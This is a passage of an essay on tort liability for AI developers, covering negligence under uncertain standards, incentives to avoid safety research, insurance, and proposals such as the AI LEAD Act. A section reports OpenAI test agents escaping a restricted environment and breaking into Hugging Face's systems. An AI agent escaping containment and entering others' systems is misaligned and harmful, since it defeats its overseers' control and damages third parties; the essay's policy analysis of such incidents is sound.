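When the standard is uncertain, q, the probability that the firm is held liable for an accident, is usually below 1 and depends on how careful the firm was. Because the firm sometimes escapes liability, preventing an accident saves it less than the accident would have cost the victims, so it may take too little care. But extra care also makes the firm less likely to be held liable for the accidents that still happen, so it may take too much.

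Suppose an accident with an AI model would cost outsiders $100 million, and the chance of one is 2 percent if the developer takes no precautions. A filter that blocks dangerous requests costs $0.6 million and lowers the chance to 1 percent. A second filter costs another $0.6 million and lowers the chance to 0.5 percent. The first filter is worth buying because it prevents $1 million of expected harm, but the second prevents only $0.5 million, which is less than its price. The table shows the total expected cost in millions of dollars, first for everyone combined and then for the developer under four patterns of liability.

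| | No filter | One filter | Two filters | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters plus expected harm | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | One |
| (a) Accurate negligence | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | One |
| (b) Liable for every accident | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | One |
| (c) Liable in 95%, 70% and 10% of accidents as care rises | 1.90 | 1.30 | 1.25 | Two |
| (d) Liable in 20% of accidents, whatever the care | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | None |

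When courts apply the negligence standard accurately, a developer that uses one filter has done what the law requires and pays nothing for accidents. Being liable for every accident would cost the developer more, but it would still choose one filter.

In (c), adjudicators are inconsistent but tend to favour careful developers. The second filter cuts the developer's expected liability from $0.70 million to $0.05 million. Fewer accidents account for $0.35 million of the saving, and a lower chance of being held liable for the remaining accidents accounts for $0.30 million. Because the total saving of $0.65 million exceeds the filter's cost, the developer spends $0.6 million to prevent $0.5 million of harm.

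In (d), care doesn't affect the chance of liability, so only the first effect is left and the developer takes no precautions. This could happen where few victims sue, or where most cannot prove what went wrong.

Verdicts alone could mislead someone into thinking that (d) is the stricter system, because developers with no filters lose after 20 percent of accidents in (d), while developers with two filters lose after 10 percent in (c).

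Craswell and Calfee show that firms may take too much care even when courts are unbiased, meaning they are equally likely to set the standard too high or too low. Too little care is most likely when the best precautions would remove nearly all the expected harm, because there is little liability left to escape by taking more care. Firms that dislike risk will lean further towards too much care. The same arithmetic applies to comparative fault if q stands for the share of the blame, such as the 33 percent that the Miami jury assigned to Tesla.

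A cheap measure that impresses a court more than it prevents accidents can also distort the choice. Suppose that in (c) a prominent warning costs $0.05 million and prevents no accidents, but lowers the chance of liability from 95 to 40 percent without a filter and from 70 to 30 percent with one. The developer would then expect to pay $0.85 million with only the warning and $0.95 million with the warning and one filter, so it would buy the warning and no filter. Courts in Georgia and Hangzhou counted warnings as reasonable care in rulings on chatbots, though Tesla was held liable in Miami despite its warnings.

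### Changing the damages or the rule

Economists have long advised courts to divide damages by the chance of liability, to make up for the accidents in which a firm escapes liability. This works in (d), where damages of five times the loss would give the developer the same costs as liability for every accident and lead it to fit one filter. In (c) it makes the problem worse. A developer with one filter is liable in 70 percent of accidents, so damages would rise to about 1.43 times the loss, and the advantage of adding the unnecessary second filter would grow from $0.05 million to $0.33 million. Reducing damages to between about 50 and 90 percent of the loss would correct the problem. Punitive damages act as a multiplier, but courts award them for knowledge or malice, which may have little to do with the chance of escaping liability.

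Another remedy is to charge a careless firm only for the harm that the missing precaution would have prevented. In (c), a second filter would prevent only half of the accidents that happen with one filter, so the developer's expected liability with one filter would fall from $0.70 million to about $0.35 million, and the developer would stop at one filter. Craswell and Calfee find that firms under such a rule never take too much care but may take too little.

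A legislature could also change the formal standard. In their model, this usually moves care in the same direction, but by less than the change in the standard. They add that very little is known about how new jury instructions change the pattern of verdicts. Cupp and Polage's mower experiment suggests that changing only the standard's label does not change verdicts much.

Large companies sometimes prefer a clear rule to a lenient one. Baker and Raskolnikov explain in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a firm gains nothing from exceeding a vague requirement by a wide margin but loses if it falls short. Greater uncertainty makes both outcomes more likely, and small changes in the firm's care do little to help. An AI developer might therefore accept a demanding test if passing it settled whether the developer was at fault.

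### When the safety file becomes evidence

Besides choosing its precautions, a developer has to decide whether to study the risks. In Viscusi's experiments, jurors gave harsher punishments to companies that had weighed safety against cost.

Suppose engineers at the developer that pays for every accident study the second filter and correctly report that it costs $0.6 million and prevents $0.5 million of harm. If the company leaves the filter out and an accident happens, the claimants' lawyers will show the jury the report. If this doubles the award, stopping at one filter would cost $2.6 million in all, compared with $1.7 million for fitting both. Without the report, one filter would have cost $1.6 million. The company therefore saves money by fitting a filter that costs more than the harm it prevents, or by not studying the filter at all.

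A developer's incentive to avoid the study depends on what it would do without one. If it would fit one filter anyway, avoiding the study saves $0.1 million. But if it would fit none, which would cost it $2.0 million, the study is worth doing even if juries react badly to it. Punishing written analysis should therefore discourage fine comparisons between precautions more than it discourages basic testing.

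In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) apply a similar argument to the AI industry's public warnings. Product liability depends heavily on whether a danger was foreseeable, and punitive damages depend heavily on whether the company knew of it and sold the product anyway. The companies that describe the risks of AI most openly therefore supply the best evidence against themselves. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they write, and they expect companies' chief lawyers to press for milder language.

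They also report the opposite view, that developers may escape the worst liability because they often spoke about the dangers and worked to reduce them. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, similarly advises companies that use autonomous systems to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable and take it as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

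In the rulings so far, records of how a company handled risk have both helped and hurt it. OpenAI defeated Walters with evidence of its work to reduce errors, and the Hangzhou company won with its warnings and security filing. Tesla's records of McGee's 23 strikeouts hurt it because they showed a danger it had done little about. Records of a risk are probably much less harmful when they also show what the company did about it. But no developer can act on every risk it finds, and a claimant's lawyer will look for the ones it decided to accept.

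The argument for saying less is weaker for compensation than for punitive damages. In negligence, a company is liable for dangers it should have known about as well as those it knew about, so ignorance is not a complete defence. The jurors in Kaley's case decided whether YouTube knew or should have known. For punitive damages, courts usually look for actual knowledge or something close to it, and a company that never ran the test can more easily deny that it knew.

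Fixing a product can also create evidence, because a new design may suggest that the old one was defective. US states differ on whether a jury may hear that evidence, but lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit.

### Meta's research on its own users

In September 2021, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram was harming teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether the company should stop studying its effects on users' mental health (Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*). In an email quoted in 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* (2026), he wrote that Apple did not seem to study such harms and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He was comparing the criticism the two companies received, and the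 email does not show that he was thinking of lawsuits.

Lawyers did become more involved in Meta's research. Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years and studied its virtual reality products, told the US Senate in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage. He said they blocked entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge, and edited nearly all of his reports after the leaks of 2021. He also said that researchers then often lacked the evidence they needed to argue for safer products. If he is right, legal review reduced Meta's care over product safety as well as its records.

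Meta denies much of this. It says its lawyers never edit results and that it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage (2025), another former researcher, quotes the company as saying it changed its procedures to make research accurate and high-quality. Savage replies that the lawyers were prohibiting topics instead of suggesting better methods. Meta also abandoned a study of people who had deactivated Facebook. According to TechSpot, the company said the method was flawed and denied hiding the findings.

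In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court in Washington, D.C. reviewed four of the documents to decide whether Meta could keep them confidential. In messages from 2022 and 2023, researchers recounted lawyers' advice to "remove", "block" or "limit" research on teenagers, in some cases because state investigators or claimants might use the findings. Conversations with lawyers are normally confidential, but Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents because she found probable cause to believe that the company had sought the advice to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", Engadget reported.

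An appeal court in Washington declined to intervene in July 2026 because the ruling was not a clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). But in the federal suits in California, judges refused to apply the same crime-fraud exception to Meta's research documents in January (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*) and in June (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). Judge Gonzalez Rogers did, however, decline to bar Sattizahn from testifying about what the lawyers told him. She planned to decide message by message, since a lawyer's business advice is not necessarily confidential (Daily Journal).

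Asking lawyers to review safety research may therefore not protect a company. The review can itself become evidence, probably worse than the original finding, because it suggests that the company understood the danger well enough to hide it. A study that nobody carries out leaves much less evidence, so the strongest incentive is to prevent research before it starts.

### Effects on safety and new products

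Studies of how liability affects companies usually measure new products or research spending because safety is hard to measure, since accident rates also depend on how people use products and what regulators require. Mark Geistfeld's survey *Products Liability* (1997) describes a comparison of American litigation and accident rates that found no visible benefit from the growth in lawsuits, but the data did not separate accidents caused by defective products from the rest. The best of the surveys he reviews covered 101 senior executives of large companies. Over half of the companies had added safety features because of liability, and about 20 percent had held back new products.

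In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that manufacturers' product innovation rose with expected liability costs at low to moderate levels and fell at very high levels. For the average firm in their sample, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15 percent. But the figures compare different firms in the 1980s, and companies with new products pay more for liability insurance, so innovation may have caused some of the higher liability costs.

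The clearest evidence of harm comes from medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990. Many of its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Suppliers of polymers and silicone then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including products unrelated to the lawsuits, such as heart valves. Patenting of implants other than jaw and breast implants fell by 36 percent relative to other medical devices. American firms lost ground to foreign ones, which could more easily find other suppliers. DuPont's patenting of polymers did not suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business.

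In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. Their estimate doesn't subtract any benefit from avoiding unsafe devices. Galasso and Luo expect the same problem in AI and robotics, where harms are hard to predict and many innovators are small firms likely to go bankrupt.

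An AI developer that sells access to one model resembles DuPont because it may be the only solvent defendant when a start-up fails. It might refuse to serve medical start-ups if they brought in little revenue but much of the risk. But DuPont did not help design the jaw implants, while a developer decides how its model behaves. An exemption as broad as the one Congress gave suppliers would remove the developer's reason to make the model safer.

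Lawsuits against the maker itself seem to do less lasting damage. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a major set of suits was active, about seven years on average, the firms were about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product of the same type. Neighbouring types of product were unaffected, patenting did not slow, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the suits were also safer than earlier ones, judging by reports of deaths and injuries.

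For two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration collected some reports of device failures in a database that it did not disclose. The same study found that whether the public could see such reports significantly affected the likelihood of litigation. Companies that expect this effect may resist a public register of AI accidents, although they could also learn from one another's reports.

These results come from industries with long experience of lawsuits, and medical devices also need government approval. They are more useful as evidence that liability can change what companies develop than for predicting how large the effect on AI will be.

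### Insurance and settlements

Insurance can weaken the incentives in Craswell and Calfee's model. If an insurer covers all of a developer's liability and charges the same premium whatever precautions it takes, each filter costs $0.6 million and saves the developer nothing. In the 1970s American insurers rarely adjusted product liability premiums to the risk, according to a government study that Geistfeld cites. The share of the cost that manufacturers self-insured rose from about 5 percent in 1970 to 52 percent in 1979, and insurers began to price risk more closely. A policy restores the incentive if the premium falls by about as much as the filter reduces expected claims. To work out that discount for a new AI model, the insurer would need the developer's test results, which a nervous developer might prefer not to record.

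Insurers also charge more when they are unsure how likely or how large claims will be, so unevenly applied standards can raise a developer's costs even if the average verdict stays the same. This extra charge gives the developer no reason to add a filter unless the filter reduces the insurer's uncertainty, but it may lead the developer not to release the product at all.

Settlements preserve the incentive to take care if their amounts track the verdicts both sides expect. In (c), a developer with two filters should settle for much less than one with none. But a developer facing thousands of claims may settle them all for similar sums to end the litigation. If every victim accepts 20 percent of the loss whatever precautions the developer took, then, as in (d), the developer spends least by taking none. Confidential settlements also keep other developers from learning which design caused the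 harm.

Fear of bad publicity may lead a developer to take care even where it expects to pay little in court. In one of the studies Geistfeld reviews, reports of product suits reduced the value of a company's shares by more than the suits cost.

### Harms larger than the firm

Suppose the developer has $40 million in assets and no insurance, so it can lose at most $40 million from the $100 million accident. If it is liable for every accident, it expects to pay $0.8 million without a filter and $1.0 million with one, including the filter's cost, so it will fit none. If courts apply negligence accurately, it will still fit one filter, because the filter costs $0.6 million and ends its liability.

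Limited assets therefore weaken liability for every accident sooner than they weaken accurate negligence. In this example, the first filter is worthwhile only if the developer has more than $60 million under liability for every accident, but more than $30 million is enough under accurate negligence. Uneven enforcement removes this advantage of negligence. If courts impose liability in 95 percent of accidents with no filter, 70 percent with one and 10 percent with two, the $40 million developer expects to pay $0.76 million, $0.88 million and $1.22 million respectively, so it fits neither filter. A richer company facing the same courts would have fitted both.

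Higher damages do not make the developer more careful, since it already stands to lose everything it owns. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability, which may let a victim collect from a richer company that supplies the developer. That gives the supplier a reason to supervise its customers, or to stop supplying them, as the polymer makers did.

Companies can also limit their assets on purpose. Geistfeld cites a study finding that growing liability appeared to have increased the number of small corporations in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980. A parent company that wants this protection has to separate the risky work while the product is still in research, even if one organisation could do the work more cheaply. An AI company could similarly leave its most dangerous applications to a small firm with few assets, which would have little to lose from an accident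 and little reason to pay for a filter.

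## What to expect from the main AI liability proposals

Members of Congress, state legislators and law professors have proposed new rules for harm caused by AI. Some call their proposals strict liability, but most would still have an adjudicator decide whether a design, safeguard or warning was good enough, so the older cases are a fair guide to how the new rules would work. Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by early December 2026.

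### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would let people sue an AI developer in federal court on four grounds. On each, they would also have to show that the failure caused their harm.

| Ground | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer took too little care, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk |
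| Poor warnings | The developer took too little care in warning of a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen |
| Broken promise | The system did not match a specific claim the developer made about it |
| Dangerous defect | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, however careful the developer was |

The bill's dangerous-defect ground follows section 402A. Its alternative-design rule comes from the 1998 Restatement and applies only to the careless-design ground. A claimant could argue that a dangerous-defect suit doesn't require proof of an alternative design, and a developer would reply that a design can't be defective unless a better one existed. Nevada's judges sided with the claimant on a similar question in *Trejo*. How courts settle this would probably affect how many suits reach a jury more than how juries vote, since the claim's label made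 little difference to Cupp and Polage's jurors.

On the careless-design ground, a jury could infer a defect without identifying a specific one if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not come solely from something else. Similar reasoning let Welge's suit over the peanut jar go forward. This inference would help the parents of a toddler hit by a robot mower, because mowers seldom run over children when they work properly. It would help Adam Raine's parents less, because suicides have many causes unconnected with chatbots.

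The bill treats every AI system as a product, which would remove the obstacle Judge Kuhl raised to product claims over social media. The definition is broad enough to include algorithms that choose posts for a feed. A model's unexpected behaviour counts as part of its design, though a claimant would still have to show the risk was foreseeable. Harm includes financial and reputational injury, so, unlike in Europe, a customer whose AI agent made a disastrous trade could sue. According to its opening findings, the bill does not implicate expressive speech, but OpenAI could still raise a First Amendment defence in a suit over what ChatGPT wrote.

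Deployers would be better protected than developers under the bill. A company that uses an AI system as the developer intended would normally be liable only if the developer could not be sued or could not pay. An American airline in Air Canada's position would probably not be liable under the bill, but the customer could still sue under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

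When the developer and deployer are both at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable", but only for the harm its own conduct caused. That looks much like proportionate liability, so in Nguyen and colleagues' leaked-manuscript case, the author might still be unable to recover the penniless editor's share from the AI company.

Three more senators from both parties and an independent signed on in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. But in June another tracker, BillTrack50, still listed the bill's last action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass the bill before its two-year term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

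If the Durbin-Hawley bill became law, developers would face more suits for damages and more jury trials, under a design standard close to negligence. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, praised the bill for letting victims "seek justice in front of a judge and jury", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, which could compensate more victims but couldn't change how careful developers had been.

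### Rogue agents and the Hugging Face break-in

Senators became more interested in liability after OpenAI's test agents escaped a restricted environment in July 2026 and got into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

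Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September under the state's computer-access law. The group wants an order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI called the suit meritless but acknowledged that the breach was serious. California itself sued on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing their cybersecurity skills at the time. It has a better chance of arguing that it reasonably believed the test environment would contain them.

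Criminal hacking law is harder to apply to the break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September that prosecutors may have to prove intent, a requirement written with human hackers in mind. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm thought state tort law and federal consumer protection law could already hold AI companies accountable, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

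Hawley, who chaired the hearing, stated the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill he introduced with the Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is narrower. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its terms. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable measures against it. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil suits.

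For developers this is a negligence test, although Hawley earlier spoke of "reckless" design. A jury would decide whether the safeguards were reasonable for an agent with known abilities, much as the Miami jury considered whether Tesla had done enough after recording McGee's 23 strikeouts. Logs of earlier escapes would be strong evidence against a developer that made no changes. Skipping the tests would not protect a developer, because "should have known" covers dangers that an ordinary developer would have found.

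Developers would probably respond by spending more on isolating and monitoring their agents, including during tests. The criminal provisions would matter less often because guilt is harder to prove, but even a small chance of prosecution might influence executives, since insurance cannot cover a prison sentence.

In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Contracts protect third parties least because they never agreed to any terms. Democrats will control both chambers from January and may try to clarify when AI companies are liable, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters. No specific bill had emerged from those plans by 10 November.

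### New Jersey and the federal override

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims and set rules on content and data privacy. According to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, sponsors introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and two weeks later a committee approved it and sent it to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. EPIC, a privacy group, helped write the model bill that supporters say A5607 is based on.

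The closest case is Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, in which Judge Conway treated the app as a product for some claims and not for others. Under the New Jersey bill, a family would no longer have to establish that the chatbot is a product. The family would still have to persuade a jury that the chatbot was defective and had caused the harm, and the developer could still argue that the claim punished speech. The bill would therefore help families reach trial more than it would help them win. It could also affect chatbots outside New Jersey, because developers may find it cheaper to change a chatbot for all users than to maintain a separate version for the state.

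Congress could stop such state laws from taking effect. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They also discussed a federal duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Because an official would judge the precautions before any accident, hindsight bias should affect the decision much less than it would a jury's.

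The effect of a federal override would depend on what counts as a "state AI law". A narrow definition would block the New Jersey bill but not the Raine family's negligence claim, since negligence law applies to everyone, while a broad one could block both. Even a narrow override might give developers a new defence. In *Geier*, Honda defeated a suit because the claim conflicted with a federal safety rule, and a developer whose safeguards the commerce secretary had accepted would try the same argument.

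According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe. A broad override would also undercut that approach, because most of those lawsuits rest on state law. In September, consumer and AI safety groups, including ARI, asked senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026).

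### Letting a malfunction reach the jury

Courts could change the law of negligence without waiting for Congress. Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts should keep negligence as the main rule for AI developers but borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. A claimant could then take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaved much as a person would in committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect.

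If an AI agent emptied a customer's bank account and sent the money to a stranger, Ramakrishnan's rule would let the customer take the case to a jury without identifying a missing precaution. It would be enough that a person who did the same thing would be a thief. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional injuries caused by such behaviour.

Under this approach, Mark Walters might have overcome the judge's objection that he had no expert on what a careful publisher does, because a false accusation of embezzlement is close to an intentional wrong. He would still have lost, because he could show no damage and the only person who read the accusation did not believe it.

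The doctrine lets a claimant's case reach a jury but does not guarantee a win. Jurors may still excuse the company, as one participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study did over the deleted files. Courts also refuse to infer a defect when other explanations are plausible, as in the spark detector case. An AI developer would look for similar explanations, such as that a user deliberately tricked the model or a customer retrained it.

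Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and he wants government or independent experts to check their work before harm occurs. Meta's experience with research on its own users supports that worry. His malfunction rule would partly reduce the problem, because once a plaintiff can reach a jury by showing that a strange accident happened, a developer with no test records has little evidence that it was careful. But a developer with bad test results would still be worse off than one that never ran the test.

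### Paying for the catastrophe that nearly happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, goes further than Ramakrishnan. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027, he argues for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. Because a company cannot pay for more harm than its assets and insurance cover, the punitive damages would apply to near misses, meaning accidents that did limited damage but revealed a risk of something much worse.

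An AI system's small accidents might cost $200,000 each and be 10,000 times as common as a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. If the developer could pay at most $10 billion, the court would spread the unpaid $90 billion over 10,000 small accidents, adding about $9 million to the $200,000 for each. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe while it could still pay.

Nobody knows whether the ratio of 10,000 is right. If the true figure were 1,000, the right award would be $90 million. Jaeger's participants reacted more strongly to probability than to the size of a loss, so juries might not follow the arithmetic even if experts agreed on it. The most obvious source for the probability is the developer's own risk assessments, so the developer would have another reason not to write them.

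Constitutional limits on punitive damages are another obstacle. In the example, punitive damages are 45 times the compensation, about the same ratio as in the General Motors verdict, and the Supreme Court now rarely allows a ratio of ten or more. At just under ten times the compensation, punitive damages would be less than $2 million and would cover only about a fifth of the risk. Courts also normally require malice or something close to it, while Weil's argument applies equally to a developer that meant no harm. A legislature could change the state rules on malice, but not the constitutional limit.

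The Hugging Face escape is the closest real example. If the company's losses turn out to be small, ordinary compensation will barely reflect how dangerous the escape was. California's suit, or another government action, is probably a more realistic way to penalise such an event than Weil's rule, which no court or legislature has yet adopted.

### Judging performance instead of the blueprint

Another scholarly proposal would change what counts as a defect. The 1998 Restatement makes sellers strictly liable for products that depart from their intended design, which works for a peanut jar. But an AI product's intended design may include a safety goal, such as "stop for people". The mower would then depart from its design every time it hit a child, even if the network missed only one person in a million. A rival that never adopted the goal might not be liable on this ground, so the rule would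 penalise makers for trying to be safe.

Under a performance-based test, the question would instead be whether the product was more dangerous in use than ordinary users would expect after an adequate warning. This returns to the consumer-expectations idea in section 402A. A mower whose box promised that it "stops for people" would fail the test if it ran over a toddler at dusk. The result might be different if the box had said, in large type, that the mower fails to stop for one small child in five at dusk. Such a warning would be meant partly to deter parents from buying the mower for gardens where children play.

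The closest case is *Parsons*, where the cruise control did what its manual said it might do. Such a test would reward developers for measuring and publishing error rates, since a system that stayed within its published limits would usually pass. It would be less satisfactory for people who never saw the warning. Naibel Benavides Leon was standing beside a road when a Tesla killed her, and nothing in its manual could have affected what she expected. Consumers would also often have no settled expectations about a new AI product. A California court rejected the consumer-expectations test for this reason in a mother's claim against Tesla.

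### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes two versions. In the first, developers would accept a central regulator in exchange for immunity or a firm limit on liability. In the second, an industry or standards body would define best practices, and companies that followed them would be protected. A start-up could ignore the standard in the second version and rely on its own methods and insurance.

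Under a safe harbour, an adjudicator would decide only whether the developer had complied with its terms, not whether the developer had been reasonable. Existing law usually treats compliance as evidence, not a complete defence, and the AI LEAD Act would do the same. The Hangzhou ruling comes closest to a safe harbour in practice, because the court accepted the usual precautions and a security filing as enough to show reasonable care.

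Careful developers could benefit greatly from a standard that guaranteed protection from liability. The developer in the filter example bought an unnecessary second filter because courts were inconsistent. If such a standard required one filter, the developer would stop at one, which is the best level of care. But if it required only a warning, the developer would provide the warning and no filter, and victims would have no claim. The outcome depends almost entirely on who writes the standard, and AI companies know more about the subject than most of the people who would check their work.

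A workable standard may also be some way off. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) cites the "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" described in the US government's AI risk management framework. Auditors face the same difficulty because they need something definite to measure. At the White House in September 2026, AI executives signed a document recommending layers of controls and audits. President Trump called the document "morally binding". For now, passing an audit would help a developer persuade a jury but would not stop the suit.

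Ball prefers contracts that AI systems negotiate, with a shield against tort claims for participating companies. Contracts can divide risk sensibly between a developer and its business customers, but they protect bystanders much less because bystanders have no chance to negotiate. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for them. He does not expect the system to handle catastrophes, and he thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent them.

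### What the critics get right

Critics of jury trials argue that people without technical training can't judge a neural network's design. Some evidence supports them. Hindsight made participants harsher in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment, and most of Cupp and Polage's jurors were too lenient about the $3 clutch. But professional judges also show hindsight bias, and Rachlinski and Wistrich found that judges were harder on self-driving cars than on human drivers.

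Many AI cases also depend on choices that jurors can understand without technical training. They can judge Tesla's decision to let Autosteer run on unsuitable roads, or a missing age check, about as well as they judge a roof or a fuel tank. Clear instructions also help jurors, as they did in Cupp and Polage's experiment. The objection is much stronger when the dispute is about how a developer trained its model and the experts disagree. In those cases, inspection before release has an advantage.

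The complaint that strict liability taxes useful products is partly correct. Suppose the developer's model earns $1.2 million before safety and liability costs and provides $3 million of benefits to people who don't pay for them. Under strict liability, the developer pays $0.6 million for one filter and $1 million for the remaining harm. It therefore withdraws the model, and the public loses $3 million of benefits to avoid $1 million of harm. If courts apply negligence accurately, the developer pays only for the filter and stays in business. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits to outsiders.

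The same numbers can also support strict liability. If outsiders gained nothing, the model would cost society $1.6 million and earn only $1.2 million, yet a negligence rule would leave it on the market. The loss of medical implants after the Vitek bankruptcy shows that liability can also drive useful products off the market, especially when suppliers earn little from a risky use. That objection therefore holds against Weil's proposal wherever a model's benefits to outsiders are large. It is weaker against the AI LEAD Act if courts require proof of an alternative design, because a developer would then rarely pay for harm that no reasonable design could have prevented.

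Other critics think negligence is too easy to satisfy, because a company can look careful by collecting policies, warnings and certificates, whatever its product does. They have good reason to worry. In the first chatbot rulings, courts in Georgia and Hangzhou gave considerable weight to warnings and to the company's own account of its precautions. Choi suggests judging AI developers by professional custom, as courts judge doctors. This would make the problem worse if the custom were poor, although he thinks it would still catch obviously unacceptable practices.

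Documentation did not protect Meta, or Tesla in Miami, because the claimants could test the companies' accounts. Meta's own documents undermined its assurances about safety, and the claimants against Tesla had experts and the car's data. The AI LEAD Act would help claimants a little by letting those who win recover their lawyers' fees and reasonable litigation costs. That would make an expert affordable in a suit over a serious injury, but someone with $880 at stake will seldom risk paying one before knowing whether they will win.
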